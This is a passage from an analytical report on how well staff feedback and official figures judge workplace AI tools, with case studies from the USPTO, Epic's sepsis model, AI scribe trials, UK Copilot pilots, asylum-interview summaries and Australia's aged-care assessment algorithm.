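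In a pilot that began in October 2025, the office also offered applicants an AI search, sending them up to ten ranked documents before an examiner had looked at the application. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) suggested that the search might uncover documents the examiner would otherwise miss. The pilot could also have provided a good test of the search, since each application would eventually have two searches to compare.

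Few applicants joined. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions for 3,200 places and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. By then it had waived the $450 fee, doubled the number of places and extended the deadline to June, as Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026) reports. The pilot has since closed, and OBWB notes that little information about it has appeared.

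IPWatchdog interprets the low participation as a sign that patent lawyers doubted the quality of the results. That is possible, but most of those who stayed away had never seen any results, and applicants have an obvious reason not to pay for evidence against their own applications. One attorney who took part reported that, for one application, three of the ten documents were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were much worse. With all 76 applications, the office could estimate the share of useful lists only to within about 11 percentage points either way, compared with two points if it had filled the 3,200 places.

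The USPTO's plans for generative AI are more careful. In April 2026 examiners were not yet allowed to use it for official work, though supervisors could try out a tool. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), the office promises not to expand its use without clear evidence of better quality. It intends to measure time saved, the clarity of examiners' first decisions, how many applications need further rounds, and examiners' satisfaction. Staff feedback is one measure among several, which seems about right, as long as the office publishes the results even when they are bad.

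### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a vendor figure involves Epic's sepsis model. Epic told hospitals that the first version had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. Epic disputes their findings.

The team studied records of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's score was high enough to set off an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of these, so about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms.

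A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), examined when the model raised its score. Counting only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was about 0.62. When the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect an infection, it fell to around 0.5, no better than chance. The model seems to have been picking up the doctors' suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered. Including those late scores therefore overstates what the software contributes. A nurse who complained that the alert only told her what the team already knew would have been describing this problem accurately.

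Epic has since revised the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that the new version relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Those changes address much of what the critics had found, so the 2021 figures and nurses' complaints from the same period describe the earlier version. Because of local training, a single AUC can no longer describe the model at every hospital. Each hospital needs a figure for the version it runs, based on data from its own patients before treatment started.

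### How the figures go wrong

Epic's first AUC came from different patients than those Michigan's doctors were treating. Differences between the test data and the site can mislead even if the model ranks patients equally well in both places. Michigan found that the model caught roughly 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged roughly 17% of other patients. At those rates, about one alert in eight is right on a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, one in 26 where 2% have it, and one in three where 20% have it. Nurses on these wards would give very different but accurate accounts of the same software.

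Institutions also tend to measure what is easiest to record instead of the outcome they want. The patent office wants valid patents, but it counted queries. In 2026 its trademark division launched an AI tool that suggests classification codes for new applications, a job that used to take months. Snell & Wilmer quotes an official's summary, "5 months into 5 seconds", and a total of 67,000 filings in roughly the first month. The speed is a real benefit, but neither figure measures how often the codes are right. Trademark staff review the codes, so the office could publish the share they change.

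Requiring staff to use a tool can also raise its usage figures overnight. The patent office receives around half a million new applications a year, so even one required search on each would add hundreds of thousands of searches. A usage chart spanning the date of the rule would make its effect look like rapid adoption.

The most general weakness of vendor and management figures is that the party being judged often does the measuring. This can bias the figures without any dishonesty, because a vendor can choose among several test sets, and a manager decides what to log and which comment goes into the summary slide. The ratio test applies to these figures as well as to complaints. A vendor with a good model would publish an AUC above 0.8, but a vendor with a mediocre one might well find some data on which it also reached 0.8, so the figure alone should shift a buyer's opinion only a little.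 The bias runs the other way when a union designs the survey. It is weaker when errors in either direction would hurt the measurer, as they would hurt Congress's auditors if someone exposed them.

### What figures can do that staff reports cannot

Logs include cases that nobody noticed. Michigan's researchers could count the 1,709 septic patients the model missed because they had records of every stay, including those in which no alert sounded and nurses had no reason to think about the software.

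Complete records also show the total number of alarms, so a hospital can calculate what share were false. A complaint of "too many false alarms" could describe a model that is wrong half the time or one that is wrong seven times out of eight, and a hospital might reasonably keep the first but not the second. The rate also lets a hospital choose its alarm threshold, because it can work out how many more patients a lower threshold would catch and how many more alarms nurses would have to answer.

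Figures are most useful for comparing two versions of a tool on the same cases. Staff see one version at a time, on different patients, and often during an outage or a bad month. A computer can run both versions on last year's records in an afternoon. The Dutch hospital that tested Kaiser Permanente's model used this kind of comparison to find that retraining improved it.

The patent office could make such a comparison with material it already has. Its quality staff studied 2021 rulings by the office's appeal board on challenged patents. In 93% of the grounds they examined, the challenger relied on at least one document that the original examiner had not had. The office reasonably argues from this that such rulings are a poor measure of examiners' work, but the same documents would make a good test of a search tool. The office could run the AI search and the older tools on the applications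 as originally filed, and count how often each tool finds the document the challenger later relied on. Some of these documents will be journal articles, which Similarity Search doesn't cover, and challenged patents are not typical, so the result would not be an error rate for the whole office. It would show whether the AI search finds more of what examiners miss than the older tools do.

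## Whether staff can tell if a tool saves time or improves their work

The patent office plans to judge generative AI partly by the time it saves and partly by examiners' satisfaction with it. Satisfaction doesn't prove that a tool saves time, but managers may treat it as proof because asking staff is much easier than timing them. Praise for a tool needs the same checks as complaints about it. AI note-taking in medicine is a good test case because hospital record systems log how long clinicians spend on their notes.

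### What clinicians felt and what the records logged

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. Most clinicians in the studies chose to use one, so their opinions are probably more favorable than those of staff who had no choice.

The most direct comparison of opinions and logs is *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), from the University of California, San Francisco. It covers 310 physicians who adopted a scribe in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 252 who answered a survey about three months later, 86.5% said the scribe had cut their documentation time, and ten said it had increased it. As a group they were right about the direction, since average time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments.

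But a physician's answer was weak evidence of how much time that physician had saved. The researchers estimated that someone whose note time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" decreased it. For someone who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly all the time an average physician used to spend on notes, the chance was 42.5%. By the ratio test, the answer is only about 1.4 times as likely from the physician who saved 20 minutes. If a physician is equally likely to be either, her giving this answer raises the chance that she saved 20 minutes from 50% to 58%. The study was too small to rule out a stronger link, and random variation in each physician's logged time would also make one harder to detect.

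A randomised trial of two products at UCLA found a similar mismatch between opinions and logs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months. Nabla cut the time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX's 1.7% change was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet DAX users' ratings of their workload improved by 40 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 32 points for Nabla users, and burnout scores improved by similar amounts in both groups. A hospital that relied on the surveys would have thought DAX at least as good as Nabla. The physicians knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement in their ratings may reflect pleasure at getting a new tool.

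The control group also helps show how much faster physicians would have become without a scribe. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds. A Nabla user who compared her notes before and after could honestly credit the scribe with all 41 seconds, though she would probably have saved almost half of that without it.

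The same caution applies to the before-and-after drop of 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour in San Francisco. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American medical centres including San Francisco. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients, or two minutes an hour. Their total time in the record system fell by only about 13 minutes, so some of the saving may have gone into other work on the records.

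### Evenings and weekends

Clinicians' accounts differ most from the logs on work outside clinic hours. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe with 79 clinicians in Hawaii. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) randomly assigned 66 practitioners in Wisconsin to receive a scribe in one of three waves. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two products in turn.

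| Study | What clinicians reported | Logged change in after-hours work |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | Those working eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to 6 | 3.6 minutes a day less, not statistically significant |
| Afshar and Baumann | Ten interviewees described after-hours work as "rare" | About 11 minutes a day less, not quite significant once the researchers removed outliers |
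| Chowdhury and colleagues | Greater satisfaction and less burnout | Largely unaffected |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | No survey | About 3 minutes less per eight scheduled hours, not significant |

Some of the gap in Hawaii comes from different ways of counting. The survey covered all 79 clinicians, while the logs covered only the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. Epic's log also counts weekday work as after-hours only before 7 am or after 5:30 pm, so it would miss the two extra hours worked by a doctor whose clinic ends at three and who writes notes until five. But the logged saving of 3.6 minutes a day is only 18 minutes over a five-day week, and most clinicians reported saving hours. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the time, or that the scribe reduced their mental load and this felt like saving time.

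Burnout results are also less consistent than individual surveys suggest. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems, reports that burnout in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The fall in Hawaii, from 59.5% to 50.6%, could have been due to chance. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, found that a new study could plausibly show no improvement in burnout. It also rated the evidence on time saved as low-certainty.

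Where burnout falls, the time saved is probably not the main cause. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to account fully for it. Buying scribes may therefore still relieve a hospital's doctors, but it probably won't let them see many more patients, since adopters in the five-centre study fitted in only about one extra visit every two weeks.

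The Duke trial is the best evidence for trusting clinicians' opinions. Unlike the UCLA physicians, the Duke clinicians had used both products. Their satisfaction rose by 2.5 points on a seven-point scale with one and 1.9 with the other, and the product they preferred also saved about three more minutes a day than the other. They probably didn't notice the three minutes, but they may have noticed that its drafts needed less correction.

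### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 government employees had Microsoft's AI assistant for the last three months of 2024. It reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, a figure that has been widely quoted.

The figure of 26 minutes saved per day comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Staff chose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The report acknowledges that the savings are self-reported and advises reading them alongside other research. Microsoft presents the same figure as nearly two weeks saved per person per year and "a significant productivity boost".

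The respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that fifth saved no time, the average for all licence holders would be nearer 21 minutes, even if every respondent had estimated correctly.

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, looked more closely at its own staff's time savings in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Analysts asked the holders of 1,000 licences to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if staff threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot.

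This correction can greatly change a result. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes producing a briefing with Copilot and thinks it would otherwise have taken 50. The simple calculation gives a saving of 30 minutes. If she then discards the draft, the corrected figure is a loss of 20 minutes.

After the correction, most uses of Copilot still saved a little time, and written work saved the most. Generating images and scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Even so, 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot.

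The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This does not show that productivity stayed the same, because only six colleagues without licences took part in the focus group and the analysts watched only 11 people carry out tasks. The correction may also be too harsh, because it counts every extra task as a loss, even though a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up may be useful.

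A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), asked staff about the quality of their work as well as their time. It compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users with those of staff without it. Users rated the quality of their output about half a point higher on average than non-users did, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the department did not allocate licences at random or survey staff before the trial, so users may already have thought better of their work. Staff were also rating their own writing, which readers might have judged differently.

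### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office piloted AI tools on work closer to that of benefits and child-welfare caseworkers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for the officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other searches the department's guidance on conditions in other countries.

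Officials logged the time they spent on each case. Those with the summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Those with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on research. Comparing two groups is better than asking people to guess how much time they saved, but the timings were self-reported, the department chose the offices by availability, and the comparison group for the summaries logged only 95 cases. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, repeated both figures to Parliament (Norris 2026, *Asylum*).

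The 23-minute saving covers only the officials who decide cases. Technical specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. For every 100 summaries, officials therefore received 91 and saved about 2,090 minutes. If the specialists spent 21 minutes checking each of the 100, the department saved no time overall. A careful check could easily take that long, since officials without the tool spent more than three times as long reviewing a transcript. Without the specialists, officials would have to catch the bad summaries themselves.

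Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said the summaries contained the right amount of information. Almost a quarter were not fully confident in the summaries, even after the specialists had removed the bad ones. Several interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left those references out to keep the pilot simple, so the complaint was correct and the department could act on it.

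The department also asked whether the summaries had influenced officials' decisions, and no interviewee thought they had. This is weak evidence, because people usually don't notice their own automation bias. A sample of decisions from each group scored similarly in quality checks. That is better evidence, though small pilots can detect only large effects.

### Why saved effort feels like saved time

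The widest measured gap between felt and actual speed comes from another occupation, software development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks (METR, 2026). They took 19% longer when they could (quoted in Willison, 2025), but believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). The models were those of early 2025, and the developers knew their own projects well, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools or other jobs. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much (quoted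 in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

One reason for such gaps is that people judge time partly by effort. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of how mentally demanding notes were to write fell by 46% and of how rushed they felt by 58%, while the logged time that regular users spent on notes fell by 21%. A clinician with a scribe no longer has to remember what the patient said, and the San Francisco researchers point out that this relief could feel like saving time even if the note takes as long as before.

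Staff also can't compare the same task done with and without the tool. A doctor writes each note only once, with an AI scribe or without one, so she has to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

Finally, people forget the time they spend checking and correcting, or someone else does that work. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that the physicians spent "nontrivial time" reworking the drafts. They also said some things during visits partly for the scribe, and a log of note-writing would miss that time. Notes in Hawaii grew by 7%, so the next clinician has more to read. Other people can also benefit. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes dropped from 250 to 35, which cut the hospital's costs by $4.4 million. No survey of clinicians would have measured that saving.

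These problems affect negative reports just as much. When patent examiners told their office that AI tools "prolong examination time", they were also estimating an average without seeing how long the same work would have taken without the tools. A tool that crashes or returns irrelevant documents is tiring to use and may feel slower than it is. Until somebody times the searches, the examiners' claim deserves about as much trust as the civil servants' estimate of 26 minutes.

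### Questions staff can and cannot answer

The studies suggest that the reliability of an answer depends more on the question than on whether the answer is favourable.

| Question | Reliability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool get wrong in this case? | High | Staff have the patient or the file, and someone else can check |
| Does it crash or leave out information you need? | High | It happens in front of them |
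| How tiring is the work? | High | Nobody else can observe it directly |
| Which of two tools that you have used is better? | Fairly high | They have experienced both |
| How much time does it save on average? | Low | They have to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken |
| How often is it wrong overall? | Low | They see few cases and miss some errors |
| Did it influence your decision? | Low | Influence often goes unnoticed |

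Staff can judge how tired they are better than they can judge why. If a hospital introduces an AI scribe in the same month that it hires more nurses, its doctors can report that their evenings are easier, but they may credit the wrong change.

How well staff can report specific errors also depends on what they can compare the output with. UCLA physicians reported that AI scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The physicians could notice omissions because they had been in the room with the patient. An asylum official who reads a summary instead of the transcript can notice garbled sentences but not omissions.

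Overall accuracy is even harder to judge from a small number of cases. Officials using the asylum summaries logged about three cases each per pilot phase. If 9% of summaries were bad and the specialists had removed none of them, about three quarters of the officials would have seen no bad summaries (0.91³ is about 0.75) and could truthfully have reported that they found no mistakes.

Researchers in Wisconsin tested one aspect of quality without relying on clinicians' opinions. Professional coders scored a random sample of 6,110 notes on how well each one supported the diagnosis codes on the bill. Notes drafted with the scribe averaged 6.9 out of 10, and notes written without it averaged 5.9. The clinicians could not have made that comparison themselves, because each saw only their own notes.

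## How institutions discount staff feedback

Staff are most reliable when they describe a single case that others can check, and the critics of Australia's aged-care software have described several. The software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool, is mostly rules-based and decides how much funding an older person gets for care at home. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reports a case that David Pocock, an independent senator, raised in June 2026. A man with very poor sight could still find the toilet because he knew his house well. The tool rated him mobile and continent and gave him level two funding, although he could not see which medicines he was taking. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have seen that he needed level four. His daughter moved in and was using up her long-service leave while he waited for another assessment.

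The account is second-hand, but an official could check it in an afternoon because the department has the man's answers and the rules. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, published by Pearls and Irritations, claims that assessors, care providers and families have complained of plainly wrong results since the first day. The government has repeatedly replied to such complaints without publishing a check of how often they are right.

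### The override that assessors lost

Assessors had reason to expect that they could override the tool. Health officials told a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 that assessors could do so in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. A guide for assessors from May 2025 still let them accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). Yet The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials also told the hearing the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget of May 2024. If both accounts are right, the department was still telling assessors how to use the override about a year after the government had decided to remove it.

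The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, includes a script for officials who phoned the assessors' employers just before the change, with prepared answers to awkward questions. If asked how anyone will know that the algorithm gives the correct outcome once assessors can no longer use their clinical judgement, officials were to say that it rests on data from over 22,000 assessments. If asked what happens when the client, the assessor or the delegate (the person who signs off the decision) disagrees with the result, they were to say that the client can ask for a review within 28 days. That answer includes no option for the assessor or the delegate.

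The override button stayed in the software for short-term programmes and residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of "contract management activities". It promised to be supportive and educational. But those employers share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts from the department, according to ANAO, so few will want it to find improper overrides by their assessors.

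An override log is usually the best record an institution has of where staff think a tool fails. For ongoing home care, overriding the algorithm was forbidden, so an entry in the log meant that someone had broken the rules. Officials at the April hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, and the ban meant they could have learned little from a low number.

The assessors' notes probably contain some of the missing disagreement. The tool has free-text fields, which assessors in the trials said they valued, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials defended the fields as useful for writing each person's support plan. The department could also search them for descriptions of needs that don't match the person's funding level, much as researchers in Washington State compared caseworkers' notes with their risk forms.

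### Tests of an earlier version

The figure of 22,000 comes from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for use. Taylor Fry's review, which is among the released papers, covered the data but not the model that the department was building from them. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 and would not determine funding directly.

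They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without letting it affect anyone's money. Their scope did not include whether it would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They also urged the department to validate the data further rather than rely on their opinion alone.

The review also found that assessors had used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in under 3% of assessments each, or fewer than about 660 people per scale. The consultants attributed this to most people not meeting the criteria for those questions. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests until the department reminded them partway through the trial. A large trial can therefore have fairly little data on people with dementia or several complicated needs, the people for whom one would most want a clinician's opinion.

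None of this makes the trial bad, but using its data to build the algorithm did not test the algorithm's answers. Officials conceded at another Senate hearing in June 2026 that no outside clinicians had audited the results. Blair Comley, the head of the department, pointed instead to more than 200,000 assessments during the design phase. He said it was hard to say whether the final algorithm was "97 per cent the same" as the one they had tested, but that each change could be traced to some stage of validation.

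Comley's argument has some merit, since checks along the way can catch mistakes that a single test at the end would catch too late. But a small change to the rules can change many people's levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that level four requires 50 points and a late adjustment to the algorithm raises this to 53. If 4% of people score 50, 51 or 52, this single change puts 7,200 out of every 180,000 people on a lower level.

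Removing the override was a bigger change than that. In 2022 the department tried out an algorithm together with an assessor who could correct it, so good results would be weak evidence of how well the algorithm works alone.

Outside experts have also criticised the tool's design. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that it combines 11 validated questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. They can compound when a rule requires several answers at once, because one wrong answer is enough to change the level, but chance errors can cancel out when an algorithm adds up several scores. The article's more damaging point is that no study has compared the tool's results with the services people turn out to need.

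### Blaming the inputs

When newspapers reported complaints that the tool's results were "cruel" and "inhumane", the department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The Medical Republic, in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, took this to mean that bad results were the assessors' fault. It asked the department whether that was the intended meaning but had received no answer by its deadline. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, objected that an assessor can enter the right answers and still get an entirely wrong result.

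In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the presenter asked Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, on 24 March whether an assessor's recommendation and the algorithm's result ever differ. He said no, because the algorithm only applies the rules to whatever the assessor has entered. On that description the two can't differ, because the assessor doesn't enter her own opinion of how much help a person needs. She records whether the person can walk and wash, and the rules turn her answers into a level.

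Wrong inputs are still a real problem. About 24% of assessments are done by phone, so the assessor can't see the state of the kitchen. Until mid-2026, assessors who noticed an omission could not edit an assessment they had finalised. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from 29 June delegates could send an assessment back for amendment and see the original and revised results together. That should correct honest mistakes, and the pairs of results would make a useful record of disputed cases.

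Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "not really a fix". The change may also damage the data. An assessor who is sure that the level is wrong can now change it, but only by changing the answers. Caseworkers in Wisconsin changed answers on their foster-care questionnaire to get scores that matched the decisions they wanted. If Australian assessors do the same, the department will see its algorithm and its staff agree more and more, even when assessors think the algorithm got the original answers wrong.

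Motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months, provided the clearest test of this defence. Asked in the March interview whether people with the disease would get a higher priority, Rae said that priority depended on the assessor's decisions and that the government would work with assessors to make sure they were "doing that in the right way". On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for the disease. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that this came after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in patients who were getting worse quickly. Better training would have been the obvious remedy for poor data entry, so the new pathway is decent evidence that the critics were right about this group and that the fault lay in the rules.

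### Counting only formal appeals

Rae's other defence was that few people had asked for a review. He told the ABC that 800 had done so out of 180,000 assessed since November, which is less than half a percent. Liao reports a later total of 989 requests, of which the department had finalised 606 by early June 2026, but doesn't give the number of assessments. If assessments continued at the pace implied by Rae's figure, there had been about 270,000 by then.

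| Period | Requests for review | Assessments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025, before the tool's answer was binding | 170 | More than 200,000 | Under 0.09% |
| 1 November 2025 to 24 March 2026 | About 800 | 180,000 | 0.44% |
| 1 November 2025 to early June 2026 | 989 | About 270,000 (estimated) | 0.37% |

The rate was very low, as the minister said, but it was at least four times the previous year's rate. The tool can't be blamed for the whole increase, because a new law, a new programme and new charges took effect on the same day that the results became binding. The 200,000 assessments in the first row come from the department's account of the data it used to refine the algorithm, and they may not cover exactly the same decisions as the 170 requests.

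The low rate is poor evidence that the results are right. The older person or a registered supporter must request a review in writing within 28 days. The review can take 90 days, and the presenter suggested to Rae that some people would be dead by then. The assessor, who is most likely to notice a wrong level, cannot request one. People can also challenge a result by asking for a reassessment, and Rae recommended frequent reassessment in the same interview, but the review figures would not include these requests. Pocock's constituent was waiting for a reassessment, so he may well be missing from the 989.

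Reviews can probably correct only some kinds of mistake, too. According to the department's script for the assessors' employers, the aged-care rules do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing level other than the tool's. If reviewers must follow the same rules, they can fix a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a bad rule.

Of the 606 finalised requests, the department changed the decision in 132 and upheld it in 92. Applicants withdrew 215, another 102 had no legal standing, and Liao's list does not account for the remaining 65. The department therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions it either upheld or changed. That proportion is high, but it covers only people who felt strongly enough to apply and did not withdraw, so it can't be extended to the other 270,000. A changed decision also doesn't prove that the algorithm erred, since the reviewer may have corrected an input.

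Requests also fell from about 40 a week before Rae's interview to about 20 a week in the ten weeks after it. Results could have been improving, but people could also have been hearing from their neighbours that reviews take three months and often change nothing.

### What the Ombudsman and the Senate found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman's concerns included assessors' inability to change results they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information that did not explain how the system turns answers into results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scandal. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and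 the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman rejected the department's reliance on its trials because they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation supports the assessors' complaint that they cannot correct the tool, but it does not show how often the tool needs correcting, because it did not test the tool's results.

The released papers help to explain how both sides of the dispute over secrecy could think they were right. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm, since it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the published rules cover only the first two of the algorithm's three layers. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", circumstances that make one person's care more complicated than another's, using regression equations, statistical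 formulas usually fitted to past data. Officials could therefore look inside the algorithm, but a family or an assessor with only the published rules could not. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

Other bodies reached similar conclusions. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, along with long waits and co-payments, among the features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) notes that the Senate inquiry's interim report, published in late November, recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds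 that the committee blamed flawed scoring for delays in care. Such inquiries work from submissions and hearings, so they can establish that a complaint is common and credible, but they don't produce an error rate.

The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. Rae instead proposed letting the delegate refer a case to the head of the department, according to The Weekly Source (2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of 2027.

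That review could settle the main question with fairly little work. Two clinicians could independently assess the same 400 randomly chosen people. At up to three hours per assessment, this would take up to 2,400 hours, or rather more than a year's work for one person. The results would show how often and in which direction the tool's level differs from the clinicians', and how often the clinicians differ from each other. A large gap between the clinicians would support the department's case for a standard rule.

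### Robodebt

The Ombudsman had a reason to measure the department against Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a simple calculation, not AI, to decide that people owed money to the welfare agency. The calculation spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits with no income. The calculation assigns him A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he seems to have hidden earnings throughout his time on benefits and receives a demand for repayment.

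Staff had once checked such cases with employers and could see what was going wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to warn that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. Managers replied to her, but the calculation stayed in use until late 2019. The flaw was arithmetical, so anyone with a payslip and a benefit record could have confirmed it without a survey or a count of all cases.

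The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its report (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) and made 57 recommendations. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office, which may be one reason that office has been more demanding about the aged-care tool.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. In both cases, staff objections reached senior people, but the rule they objected to stayed in force. The legal comparison is weak, because Robodebt had no proper basis in law, whereas the aged-care rules require assessors to accept the tool's level.

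### Elsa, the optional assistant

In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. The following month CNN reported that, according to three employees and internal documents, Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Officials also told CNN that it was useful for meeting notes, summaries and draft emails.

This pattern is plausible, because someone who attended a meeting can quickly see whether the notes are right, while a made-up study looks real until somebody searches for it.

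Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, accepted that Elsa could invent things, like similar models. Marty Makary, the commissioner, said that he had not heard those particular concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa. His point that the tool is optional has some force, because a reviewer who distrusts Elsa can ignore it, an option Australian assessors do not have with their tool. But reviewers can still receive a summary with an invented reference from a colleague who trusts Elsa too much.

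Leaders had been quicker to believe staff a few weeks earlier, when the agency announced its plans for generative AI in May 2025. The announcement quoted one of the agency's scientists, who said that the software did in minutes review tasks that used to take three days. That was one person's estimate of time saved, which is among the things staff judge least well. It is much easier to check whether a cited study exists, and the agency could have measured how often Elsa cited nonexistent studies by looking up the references in a few hundred of its answers. The models have changed a lot since 2025, so these accounts are weak evidence about what the assistant does now.

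### When staff lose their union

An executive order of 28 August 2025 ended union recognition for American patent examiners, eight weeks before their office made the AI similarity search compulsory. The order covered several agencies and cited national security, so its drafters probably weren't trying to silence complaints about search software. But it removed the only body that could demand to bargain over the new rule.

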